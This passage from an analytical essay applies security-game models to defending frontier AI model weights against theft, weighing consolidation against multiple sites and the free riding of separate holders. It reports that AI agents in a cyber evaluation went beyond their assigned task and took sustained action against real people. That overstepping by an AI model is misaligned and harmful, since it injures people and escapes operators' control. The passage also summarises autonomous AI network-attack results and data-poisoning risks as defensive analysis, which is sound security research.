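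In a description online by February 2017, the U.S. Coast Guard reported that Boston was still using PROTECT and that tests were under way in New York and Los Angeles. The description shows that the Coast Guard valued the program, but it includes no estimate of how many attacks the program prevented.

### Why attacks prevented are hard to count

Attacks on any one airport or port are rare. Suppose an airport faces one attack every ten years on average, and a new schedule halves the rate. The chance of seeing no attack over five years would be 61% with the old schedule and 78% with the new one. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about which schedule was better.

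Even the number of attempts is uncertain, because nobody knows how many weapons have passed a checkpoint unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues add that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, since that would require knowing how many people gave up an attack because of the defences. The police could switch the software on and off and compare the results, but this would be impractical and perhaps unethical. Jain and colleagues note that it would also change what attackers saw, so they might behave differently than they would under a permanent schedule.

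People also disagree about what counts as success. Taylor and colleagues count an attack that moves elsewhere as a success for the airport, because its security exists to protect the airport. A government responsible for both places would want to know how much damage the attack did at the new target.

Some researchers have nevertheless estimated the benefits in money. CREATE's *Landscape III Final Report* (2023) comes from the homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, where ARMOR originated. It gives these estimates:

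| Program | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $530 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $36 million |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29 million |

According to ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University, the analysis of ARMOR measured savings in operating costs at the same level of risk, while that of PROTECT measured reduced vulnerability at the same cost. Neither counted attacks prevented. In *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) conclude that analysts can value a relative improvement in security without knowing the absolute level, but only if they assume rational behaviour. The paper also reports large uncertainties about how much the risk fell. The estimates may well justify buying cheap software, but they are weak evidence that the games predict what attackers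 do.

### Defences of weights that can move

Many defences of frontier weights cannot move from site to site on a schedule. A shielded building, a chip that runs only signed code and a limit on outgoing data each protect one place all the time. Breach functions, which relate spending at a site to its risk, suit these defences better than models of random schedules do. The two authorised people whom the SL5 standard requires in the enclave at all times are a similar case. They are guards of a kind, but each enclave needs its own.

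A red team, a group of specialists who attack a system to find its flaws, is more like a patrol, because it can usually work on only one site at a time. So are auditors, government inspectors and staff who search servers for unrecorded copies of weights. Checks of outgoing data also fit the model if the holder inspects a random sample because there is too much to examine in full. Research on detecting weight theft includes proposals for such checks.

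An airport patrol has to be present during an attack, but an inspection team at a data centre may have much longer to catch an intruder, because the intruder can spend weeks or months inside a network. Suppose a holder has four equal sites and one team that spends each week at a site chosen at random. If an intruder is at that site, the team has a 20% chance of finding the intruder.

At each of the four sites, the team has a 5% chance per week of finding an intruder, so an intruder who needs eight weeks escapes notice 66% of the time. If the holder had only one site, the team would be there every week and the intruder would escape notice 17% of the time. When each of the four sites holds a quarter of the value, the expected loss is about 17% of the total with either arrangement. Four sites are better against a faster operation, and one site is better against a slower one. When every site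 holds a full copy, one site is better however long the operation takes.

The example assumes the intruder can't tell where the team is. Someone already inside a network might notice an inspection and wait for it to end, which would make even a well-designed random schedule much less useful.

Suppose a government inspected four companies at random, with an average of 1.5 inspection teams, and the companies' models were worth 10, 6, 4 and 2. Under the coverage formula, it would never visit the fourth company, which might then neglect its own security. The basic game leaves this out because it assumes that the schedule does not affect a target's value or its owner's behaviour.

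### Two proposals for AI safety

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues, including Tambe (2026), propose three uses for security games in AI safety. They claim that such games have succeeded in practice, including by saving the American government more than $100 million, and cite Farrow and von Winterfeldt among others.

Under one proposal, a company that cannot recheck all its training data would commit to random audits, concentrating on the data that would do the most harm if it were false. This data includes people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of those judgements noticeably changed a model's answers.

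The second proposal would divide reviewers among fields when a company tests a model before release. Coding mistakes may be more common than medical ones but usually do much less harm. In the third, a company with several models would decide which should handle each kind of task, knowing that attackers will look for tasks given to a weak model.

Kim and colleagues describe these games but do not solve them. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and that the range of tasks is open-ended, unlike an airport's eight terminals. They also suggest letting the attacker represent ordinary failures. That assumption is cautious, but in Powell's model a defender facing accidents as well as attackers should divide its budget differently from one facing only attackers. The targets in all three proposals are data, fields and tasks, and Kim and colleagues do not consider how many sites should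 hold a model or whether to merge them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) solves a game without patrols. The defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws in an AI system before attackers do, and how much on repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and then decides how hard to search for flaws.

Repeated testing will provably deal with every possible attack eventually if the number of attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each one, and repairs last. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each in every round, 231 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of dealing with them all. If the system keeps growing, testers may eventually deal with each attack but always have others left.

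In the game, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw first has the ratio form a/(a + m), where a is the attacker's search rate and m is the defender's. After a break-in, the attacker benefits until the defender repairs the system, which happens at rate μ. Majumdar and Chavan show that an attack stops being worthwhile once m × μ reaches a threshold, which rises with the attacker's benefit and search ability and falls with the cost of searching.

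In Majumdar and Chavan's main numerical example, the threshold is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. Doubling either rate lowers that chance to 29%, but doubling the repair rate also halves the average length of each break-in. Full deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. If a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2, the defender should buy some of each and accept a 33% chance of a break-in. These figures are illustrative and do not come from data about attacks.

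The model has only one system, so it cannot compare one site with many. It also fits weight theft less well than other break-ins, because repairing the system does not take the copy away from the thief. The thief keeps benefiting until newer AI models make the copy obsolete. If that takes ten times as long as a repair would, the effective value of μ falls from 1 to 0.1, and the discovery rate needed for deterrence rises from 4 to 40.

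## How hard the attacker tries, and at how many sites

Most of the models so far fix the attacker's effort in advance. But a thief who expects to gain more from a theft will usually spend more on it, so a site that holds more may face a larger attack. Whether consolidation is still worthwhile depends on what the attacker's effort costs and on how many sites the attacker targets at once.

Suppose the attacker sees a site's defence spending d, then chooses its own effort a, and succeeds with probability a/(a + d), as in the ratio form. A success is worth V to the attacker and each unit of effort costs it c, so it chooses a to maximise

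V × a/(a + d) − c × a

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The attacker stops when the next unit would cost more than it brings in, which happens at a = √(Vd/c) − d. Putting that effort back into the breach function gives

chance of a breach = 1 − √(cd/V)

This reaches zero when d equals V/c. At that deterrence threshold, even the first unit of effort is not worth its cost, and the attacker gives up. The table shows what happens as d approaches the threshold when V is 100 and c is 1.

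| Defence spending | Attack effort | Chance of a breach | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker tries harder as defence rises from 4 to 25, and less hard after that. If its effort had stayed at 16, the same increase in defence would have cut the chance of a breach to 39% instead of 50%. The attacker's response therefore makes the extra spending less effective, but the spending never makes a breach more likely.

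Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found the same rise and fall in the attacker's effort in a model where each site has some security before the defender spends anything. In their example, this initial security is 1, and even an enormous attack succeeds at most one time in ten. The attacker never attacks for a prize worth 10 or less. For a prize between 10 and 40, effort falls from the first unit of defence. For a prize of 500, effort rises from about 6 to 12.5 as defence rises from zero to 11.5, then falls to zero when defence reaches 49. Zhuang and Bier compare the rising part to Cold War escalation.

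Complete deterrence depends on the assumption that even the first unit of effort is a real burden to the attacker. Zhuang and Bier also consider an attacker for whom the first units are almost no burden and later ones are increasingly burdensome. As defences improve, that attacker's effort shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. They intended the model to give qualitative insights rather than guide specific decisions, because its parameters are hard to estimate.

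### Merging sites when effort follows the prize

Suppose a defender has a budget of 36 and assets worth 100. If it divides both equally among four sites, each holds 25 and has a defence of 9. The chance of a breach at each is 1 − √(9/25), or 40%, so an attacker who contests all four takes 40 on average. With everything at one site, the chance of a breach and the expected loss are the same.

The chance of a breach depends only on c and d/V, so it stays the same when the value and the budget are divided by the same number. This holds for any decisiveness exponent m. The earlier finding, that spreading is always better under the simple ratio form, differs because it assumed a single attack of fixed size. If the attacker here could strike only one of the four sites, spreading would again be much better, with an expected loss of 10.

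Deterrence also costs the same in total whether the defender spends 100 at one site or 25 at each of four. If each site instead holds a full copy, the defender must spend 100 at each, or 400 in total. In general, deterring attacks on n full copies costs n times as much as deterring attacks on one.

A defender with a budget of only 36 cannot deter the attacker, whether it guards four full copies or one. An attack succeeds 70% of the time against one of four copies defended with 9 each, but 40% of the time against a single copy defended with all 36. Merging the sites therefore cuts the expected loss from 70 to 40, as long as the prize remains 100.

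Deleting spare copies of a model does not make the remaining copy more valuable, but merging holders could create a more valuable target, because the merged site might contain several different models or a better model than any holder had before. This matters, for example, when judging whether a single AI project would attract more attacks. If merging doubles the prize to 200, the chance of a breach is 58%, still below 70%, but the expected loss rises from 70 to 115. Merging leaves the expected loss unchanged if it makes the prize 1.41 times as large.

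A defender who cares only about avoiding any breach should accept a much bigger increase in the prize, because merging the four sites makes a breach less likely unless the prize becomes at least four times as large. If the prize grows to between 1.41 and four times its original size, whether to merge therefore depends on which measure the defender uses.

These figures still assume that an attacker facing four full copies goes after only one.

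### Colonel Blotto and the thief who needs one win

In the original Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and each commander tries to win as many as possible.

Suppose each commander has six troops and there are three battlefields. A commander who sends two troops to each battlefield loses to one who sends three, three and none, and that plan loses to four, none and two. An opponent who can guess any plan can beat it by ignoring the most heavily manned battlefield and winning the other two, so good players choose their plans at random.

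A thief who wants one of several full copies needs to win at only one site, while the defender has to hold every site. Neither side has to use up a fixed supply of troops, and each can keep whatever it does not spend. Kovenock and Roberson point out that a shared budget links the battlefields in the Blotto game, whereas here the definition of winning links them.

### When it pays to attack every site

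Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied this contest under the simple ratio form, with both sides choosing their effort at the same time. In their equilibrium, the attacker puts equal effort into every site, even though it needs only one success.

Bernoulli's inequality shows why it is not. Suppose the attacker divides a total effort A equally among k sites, each with defence d, and luck at one site is independent of luck at the others. The chance that all of them hold is

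1 / (1 + A/(kd))^k

The inequality is (1 + x)^k ≥ 1 + kx for any positive x and any whole number k. Setting x to A/(kd) shows that the denominator is at least 1 + A/d, its value when the attacker puts everything into one site. Dividing the effort therefore never makes it more likely that every site holds. With a total effort of 21 and a defence of 9 at each site, the attacker has a 70% chance of breaching at least one site when attacking one, 79% when attacking two, 82% when attacking three and 84% when attacking four.

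Returns to effort diminish at each site, so the attacker does better by dividing its effort among four sites than by concentrating it on one. This reverses if small attacks achieve little. When the decisiveness exponent m is 2 instead of 1, the same total effort succeeds 84% of the time against one site but only 69% of the time when divided among four.

If the attacker can also choose its total effort, it would spend 22.3 on the four sites when m is 1 and succeed 85% of the time. It would succeed against a single copy 40% of the time, so keeping four full copies instead of one is an even worse choice than when total effort is fixed. Merging now reduces the expected loss as long as the prize grows to less than 1.62 times its old size, up from 1.41 with fixed effort.

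Clark and Konrad find that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if it has an advantage at each one. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, later proved that the equilibrium is unique. With n sites, the defender defends all of them if it values success at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does. Otherwise it sometimes defends none of them, and its expected payoff is zero. With five sites and both sides valuing success equally, it defends none 75% of the time.

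### When one random attack is enough

Kovenock and Roberson studied the same contest under the auction rule, in which the side that spends more at a site always wins it. They found that in every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one site, chosen at random so that the defender cannot prepare for it, and they call this guerrilla warfare.

A second attack gains the attacker nothing because the defender can raise and lower its spending at every site together. Suppose the defender picks a random number between 0 and 40 and spends that amount at each of four sites. An attacker who spends 20 at one site wins half the time. Spending another 20 at a second site would double the cost, but the second attack would succeed only when the first did. Under the ratio form, chance affects each site separately, so a second attack might succeed where the first failed.

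The next table applies both sets of formulas to a defender who values keeping every site at 200 and an attacker who values one success at 40. The defender's payoff is the value it expects to keep minus what it spends on defence.

| Sites | Attacker wins, ratio | Defender's payoff, ratio | Chance of an attack, auction | Attacker wins, auction | Defender's payoff, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
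| 1 | 17% | 139 | 20% | 10% | 160 |
| 2 | 31% | 93 | 40% | 20% | 120 |
| 4 | 52% | 32 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 6 | 67% | 0 | 100% | 58% | 0 |

Extra copies hurt the defender under either rule, even when the attacker strikes only one site. Under the ratio form the attacker always attacks, but under the auction rule extra copies also make an attack more likely. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes each site just often enough to make guarding it worth the cost, or 20% of the time with these prizes. Each extra site therefore adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an attack, until an attack is certain at five sites. Seeing only one attack does not show that the number of sites made no difference.

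With the same values and five sites, Kovenock and Roberson's formulas imply that a saboteur who must destroy every copy would attack 4% of the time, while a thief who needs only one copy would always attack.

The auction rule excludes luck, but Kovenock and Roberson consider it a useful benchmark whenever m is above 2, because equilibrium payoffs in contests over a single target are the same for every such m. Powell and Bier and colleagues assume that the attacker strikes one site, whereas the attacker in Kovenock and Roberson's model could strike them all but chooses not to.

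### An experiment with four boxes

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both predictions with 96 Purdue University undergraduates, in eight sessions of 12. Half the students played under the ratio rule and half under the auction rule. The instructions did not mention attack or defence. Each pair of participants put tokens into four boxes. The attacker needed to win one box, and the defender needed all four. Both sides lost every token they used.

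The defender's prize was always 200 tokens. Each student played 20 rounds in which the attacker's prize was 40 tokens and 20 in which it was 80. Students swapped roles halfway through each set and faced a randomly chosen opponent each round. They earned $25 on average, including a $20 fee for taking part.

The table shows how many boxes the attackers put tokens into.

| Rule and attacker's prize | None | One | Two or three | All four | Equilibrium |
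|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | All four |
| Ratio, 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | All four |
| Auction, 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | One, or sometimes none |
| Auction, 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | One |

Under the auction rule, the attackers mostly behaved as Kovenock and Roberson had predicted. Under the ratio rule, they should have attacked all four boxes every time, but they most often attacked only one. The paper's abstract describes these attackers as assaulting only one target, which overstates the result. They attacked exactly one box in less than half of the rounds, and the share rises above half only if it includes rounds in which they attacked none.

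Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need to win. This habit may not have reduced their earnings much. Across all attackers, those who attacked all four boxes earned almost the same on average as those who attacked one, because they often overspent and used up most of their advantage. Among attackers who spent no more than twice the equilibrium amount, those who attacked all four boxes earned an average of 6.7 tokens with the smaller prize and 29.5 with the larger, compared with 3.8 and 23.4 for those who attacked one.

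In the experiment, attackers also spent more when their prize doubled. Their average spending per box rose from 4.4 to 7.8 tokens under the ratio rule and from 4.4 to 7.7 under the auction rule. They won 68% of the time under both rules, up from 51% under the ratio rule and 33% under the auction rule. Defenders spent about the same under the ratio rule and less under the auction rule.

A state planning to steal frontier weights has more time and expertise than a student with 40 tokens, and may work out that several attacks are better than one. The students' behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a state would concentrate its effort. The students' response to a larger prize is easier to generalise, since it requires only that people try harder when they have more to gain.

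### The cost of starting another attack

The ratio model subtracts only effort from the attacker's gains, with nothing extra for starting an attack at a fourth site. In a real operation, a state may have to assemble another team, study another network and risk exposure again for each additional site. The next table gives the attacker's best total effort for each number of sites, again with four full copies worth 100, each with a defence of 9.

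| Sites attacked | Total effort | Chance of at least one breach | Profit before overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 70% | 49.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 80% | 57.8 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 84% | 61.3 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 85% | 63.2 |

Before overhead, attacking a second site adds 8.8 to the attacker's profit, a third adds 3.5 and a fourth adds 1.9. If each attack has an overhead of 10, the attacker does best by attacking one site. With an overhead of 5 it attacks two sites, and with an overhead of 1 it attacks all four. Lower overheads can raise the chance of a breach from 70% to 85% even if the cost of effort stays the same.

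Overheads also affect deterrence. Defending a single site with the whole budget of 36 leaves the attacker a profit of 16, so an overhead above 16 is enough to deter an attack. With four copies, the overhead has to exceed 49.

The unit cost of effort, c, matters even more. In this table, the attacker can strike all four sites without overheads.

| Cost of a unit of effort | Chance of a breach, one copy | Chance of a breach, four copies | Spending that deters attacks on one copy |
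|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 85% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 95% | 400 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 99.6% | 10,000 |

One copy is always safer than four, but the advantage shrinks as the attacker's cost of effort falls. When that cost is a hundredth of its original level, a defense budget of 36 gives little protection however the defender uses it.

### AI and the cost of effort

AI could lower both the cost of effort and the overheads by doing work that now needs skilled people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, without human help.

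In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially outperformed both trends. AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

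Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, in two range tests from that period, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

The latest results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. It simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

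Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model cost 61% less for the same result. If c fell by that much at a real site and the defences did not change, the chance of a breach at the single site in the example would rise from 40% to 62%.

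Those prices are not estimates of the cost of stealing frontier weights. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had no human defenders or incident response. The network was small, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The results also do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, which a company guarding frontier weights ought to have.

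The test may also understate what the models can do. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks the models could do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding them.

Better AI could help defenders too. In the ratio model, if AI cuts the attacker's cost to a quarter but also makes each unit of defence spending four times as effective, the chance of a breach does not change. AISI's tests cover only attack, so they do not show how much of the attacker's gain a well-equipped defender could cancel.

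### Many attacks at once

AI probably reduces the overheads of an attack more than it reduces the risks of exposure and retaliation. A state has to find more skilled people to run another human operation, and RAND describes a standard operation by a leading institution as involving about 100 of them for a year. Running another AI agent mainly means paying for more computing. At $168 a run, $10,000 would buy 59 attempts at a range like Zero Energy. The risks of exposure and retaliation would remain, and might grow with the number of targets.

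Reports of AI agents acting against real targets are harder to interpret. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring.

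These incidents are a problem for deterrence. The threshold V/c assumes that someone compares an attack's gain with its cost before deciding whether to attack. An agent that goes beyond its task may reach a target for which nobody has made that comparison, so defences that make an attack unprofitable may not prevent it.

The Jakarta Post also reports that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It describes the attacks as separate, so they are evidence that several attackers now use AI, but not that one attacker used it to attack many organisations at once.

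How much a thief would gain from parallel attacks depends on why attempts fail. When a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, as in the spring test on the industrial system, luck seems to matter and repetition should help. If ten independent attempts each had a 30% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, unless an early failure alerted the defender. But on Zero Energy, the two newer models always succeeded and the older one never did. Repeating the attack would not have changed the outcome for any of them, much as under the auction rule.

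However, all of those runs attacked the same network. Companies have different weaknesses, and a model that always fails at one might succeed at another, so a thief who would accept any company's weights would still have reason to try them all.

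## When each holder pays for its own defence

A thief who would accept any company's weights can choose whichever company guards its weights worst, and the other companies can do little about it. In the models so far, one defender sets the whole budget and counts every loss. With several holders, each decides what to spend and counts only its own losses.

### The losses a holder leaves out

Suppose a holder has one site that a thief is certain to attack, and the exponential breach function applies. The holder loses L if the thief succeeds, so it chooses its defence spending d to minimise

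L × e^(−kd) + d

The holder stops spending when another dollar would cut its expected loss by less than a dollar. At that point the chance of a breach has fallen to 1/(kL). A planner who counted the whole loss to society, V, would keep spending until the chance fell to 1/(kV). If V is 100 times L, the holder accepts a chance of breach 100 times as high as the planner would.

Suppose again that each $10 million halves the chance of a breach. A holder that would lose $1 billion spends $61 million and accepts a risk of 1.4%. If society would lose $100 billion, the planner spends $128 million and accepts a risk of 0.014%. Less than $70 million in extra spending would cut society's expected loss from $1.4 billion to $14 million.

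Under the ratio form, with $10 million of attack effort, the same holder spends $90 million and accepts a 10% risk, while the planner spends $990 million and accepts a 1% risk. The holder's risk is now only ten times the planner's, but lowering it to the planner's level costs another $900 million.

Nobody has measured L or V for frontier weights, so the ratio of 100 is only an illustration. The gap could be large, because a company still has its model after a theft and may lose much less than it spent on training, while the dangers Khanna described would fall mostly on other people.

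The planner's problem changes if there are n sites, the thief attacks them all and any one theft loses V. While the risks are small, the chance of at least one theft is about n × e^(−kd), so the planner minimises

n × V × e^(−kd) + n × d

Since n multiplies both terms, it does not affect the best d. Each site needs the same defence as a single site would, and both the total cost and the remaining risk grow roughly in proportion to n.

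The next table applies this to five companies with one site each. It assumes that a theft from any of them costs each of the five $1 billion, because they all lose some of their lead over the thief, and that the total loss to society is $100 billion.

| Who pays | Sites | Loss the payer counts | Total spending | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate companies | 5 | $1 billion each | $306 million | 7.0% |
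| One merged company | 5 | $5 billion | $422 million | 1.4% |
| One merged company | 1 | $5 billion | $84 million | 0.29% |
| Planner | 5 | $100 billion | $638 million | 0.07% |
| Planner | 1 | $100 billion | $128 million | 0.014% |

Merging the companies helps even if all five sites stay open, because the merged owner counts the losses that the companies used to impose on one another. It still ignores the public's losses. If a theft hurt only the company that was robbed, merging the owners without closing any sites would not change their spending. The safest arrangement is a single site with a planner's budget, but five sites with a planner's budget are four times as safe as one site with a merged company's budget.

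### Sum, minimum and maximum

In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Hirshleifer's 1983 paper on weakest-link and best-shot goods compared three rules for how individual contributions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with city walls. Protection equals the sum of the contributions if everyone works on one wall and its strength depends on their combined work. It equals the smallest contribution if each person builds a stretch and the enemy climbs over the lowest. It equals the largest if there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

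AI companies contribute to all three kinds of good. Shared intelligence about attackers is roughly the sum of what each company contributes. Keeping every frontier model away from a rival state depends on the minimum effort among the companies, because one careless company can let the state obtain a model. A secure chip design that every company may copy depends on the maximum effort among them, because they need only the best design.

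Suppose company A values success at 20 and company B values it at 4. Each unit of effort costs 1, and the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is the sum, minimum or maximum of their efforts. The table shows what each company does in its own interest and what would be best for the two together.

| Rule | Efforts of A and B | Chance of failure | Best joint effort | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
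| Sum | 3.0 and 0 | 5% | 3.2 in total | 4.2% |
| Minimum | 1.4 and 1.4 | 25% | 2.5 each | 8.3% |
| Maximum | 3.0 and 0 | 5% | 3.2 by one company | 4.2% |

Company B would pay to reduce the risk only to 25%. Under the sum rule, A alone reduces it to 5%, so B spends nothing. Varian finds that the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort under both the sum and maximum rules. Under the minimum rule, A gains nothing by doing more than B, so the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level of security for everyone.

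The sum rule looks worse when there are many participants. If ten companies each value success at 20, the risk stays at 5%, although the best joint effort would cut it to 0.5%. Under the minimum rule, ten identical companies each choose an effort of 3.0, which is also best for the group, because raising the minimum by one unit takes one more unit from each of the ten companies and benefits all ten. But this result counts only the companies' own benefits. If the public also gains from better security, all ten will do too little.

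Real companies differ, and Varian shows that when participants have different costs, adding more of them tends to make a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the minimum rule. This is because the sum depends on the participant who can provide protection most cheaply, while the minimum depends on the one who finds it most expensive. A new AI company with a good model and little money for guards would therefore lower everyone's protection against a thief who needs only one model.

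The order in which companies commit matters too. Suppose B values success at 10. Under the sum rule, A could announce first that it will do nothing and leave B to cut the risk to 10%. A would then be better off than if it had done the work itself, but the risk would be twice as high. Varian concludes that the participant with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should move first. Under the minimum rule, moving in turn helps, because the first company knows that the second will match its effort, up to the level the second wants.

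Free riding can also undermine a backup. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers organisations that assign two or more people to a key operation when one could do it alone. Adding redundancy can make a system less reliable, because each person may leave the work to the others. If two reviewers each expect the other to read an access log carefully, they might miss more than a single reviewer who knows nobody else will check it.

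### Walls around one's own land

Hirshleifer's main example of the minimum rule is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea wall. If one stretch is too low, the whole island floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a nervous inhabitant can build a wall around his own land, including the border with his neighbour, so that his protection no longer depends on what the neighbour does.

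An AI company can likewise protect at least some of its commercial advantage by guarding its own weights, even if a rival loses a similar model. The minimum rule therefore describes the public's exposure better than a company's own, and it does not imply that every company will let its security fall to the level of the most careless one.

Separate walls are wasteful, however. If two owners divide a square island, one wall around the coast has four sides, but they build five if one owner encloses his whole half and the other relies on the shared border wall. Brooks argues that this saving is a reason for collective provision that the usual theory overlooks. Companies that share one secure design save in a similar way. Joint provision can still be the worse choice if one owner cares very little about flooding, because a single wall of the same height for both may cost more than it is worth.

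### Experiments with small and large groups

Under the minimum rule, effort can be low because of bad luck as well as conflicting interests. If everyone else makes little effort, the best reply is to do the same, so even people who all want a high minimum can settle on a low one. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, nevertheless expected them to reach the highest level that all of them would accept.

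Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules with players who moved one after another. Players free-rode least under the minimum rule and most under the maximum rule, as Harrison and Hirshleifer had predicted. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt count this among the two-player games that confirmed Hirshleifer's view. The design favoured success, because a second player who can see the first player's choice has little reason to fear wasting effort.

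The results are very different when many people choose at once. The standard game comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7. In Weber's version, from *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. The original game paid 40 cents more for each outcome.

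In all seven of the original groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Of 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached 7. Weber combines these results with those of later experiments and gives the lowest choice in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
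| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A little doubt about each of the other players explains much of this. Assume that anyone who doesn't choose 7 chooses 1. With Weber's payoffs, choosing 7 is then better than choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else chooses 7. Suppose each of the others has an independent 90% chance of choosing 7. The chance that all of them do is 90% in a pair, 53% in a group of seven and 48% in a group of eight. A player in the group of eight should therefore choose 1, even though each of the others, taken individually, will probably choose 7.

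The letters from Congress went to five and to nine AI companies, and groups of those sizes usually fail in laboratory experiments. But the players in those experiments could not talk or sign contracts, and they gained nothing from effort above the minimum, whereas a company does gain something from guarding its own weights well.

Weber notes that communication helps small groups coordinate, but that large groups still find it difficult. Dietrichson and Jochem (2014) modelled players who have to pay to communicate, and found that communication makes good outcomes more likely. For many values of the model's parameters, though, the worst outcome is still the only one stable in the long run. Each player wants the group to be better informed but would rather someone else paid for it.

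Two other methods have worked in the laboratory. Weber began with pairs and gradually added people until each group had 12. When newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, several groups kept their minimum above 1, and some kept it at 7. When newcomers had not seen the results, every group fell to 1, as did all five groups that started with 12 people. In experiments by Riedl and colleagues, players could choose whom to play with. Harder-working players shut out those who made little effort, and the excluded players then learned to do more. Groups of every size reached the best outcome, and total earnings were 40% to 60% higher than when players could not choose.

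Both methods have rough equivalents among AI companies. Two companies could adopt a demanding standard first, then admit others that have seen them keep to it. Governments and large customers could refuse to buy from companies that fall short. Exclusion would be less effective against theft than it is in laboratory experiments, because a thief could still steal an excluded company's weights.

### Outspending the neighbours

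Companies that pay for their own defence can also spend too much. If the attacker strikes only one site and can see which is weakest, a company can protect itself by being better guarded than another company.

Suppose two companies each have a site worth 100 to its owner and to the attacker, and the chance of a breach is e^(−d), where d is the amount spent defending the site. A single defender paying for both sites would spend 3.9 on each and accept an expected loss of 2, for a total cost of 9.8. But if separate companies each spent 3.9, either could divert the attacker to the other by spending slightly more, so each tries to outspend the other.

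Neither company can settle on one amount, because its rival would spend slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between 4.6 and 5.6. Together they spend 10.6 on average and lose 0.6 to theft, for a total cost of 11.2. They suffer fewer thefts than they would under a single defender, but most of the extra money goes towards influencing which company the attacker targets.

This is one reason to expect Bier and colleagues' result that, in their model, the defender prefers to allocate resources centrally. A central defender can also accept an attack at the site where it does the least damage. In the earlier example where the two sides valued the sites differently, the best plan steered the attacker to a site where the defender's expected loss was 14. If that site had its own owner, the owner would add guards and push the attacker to another site, where the expected loss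 is 95.

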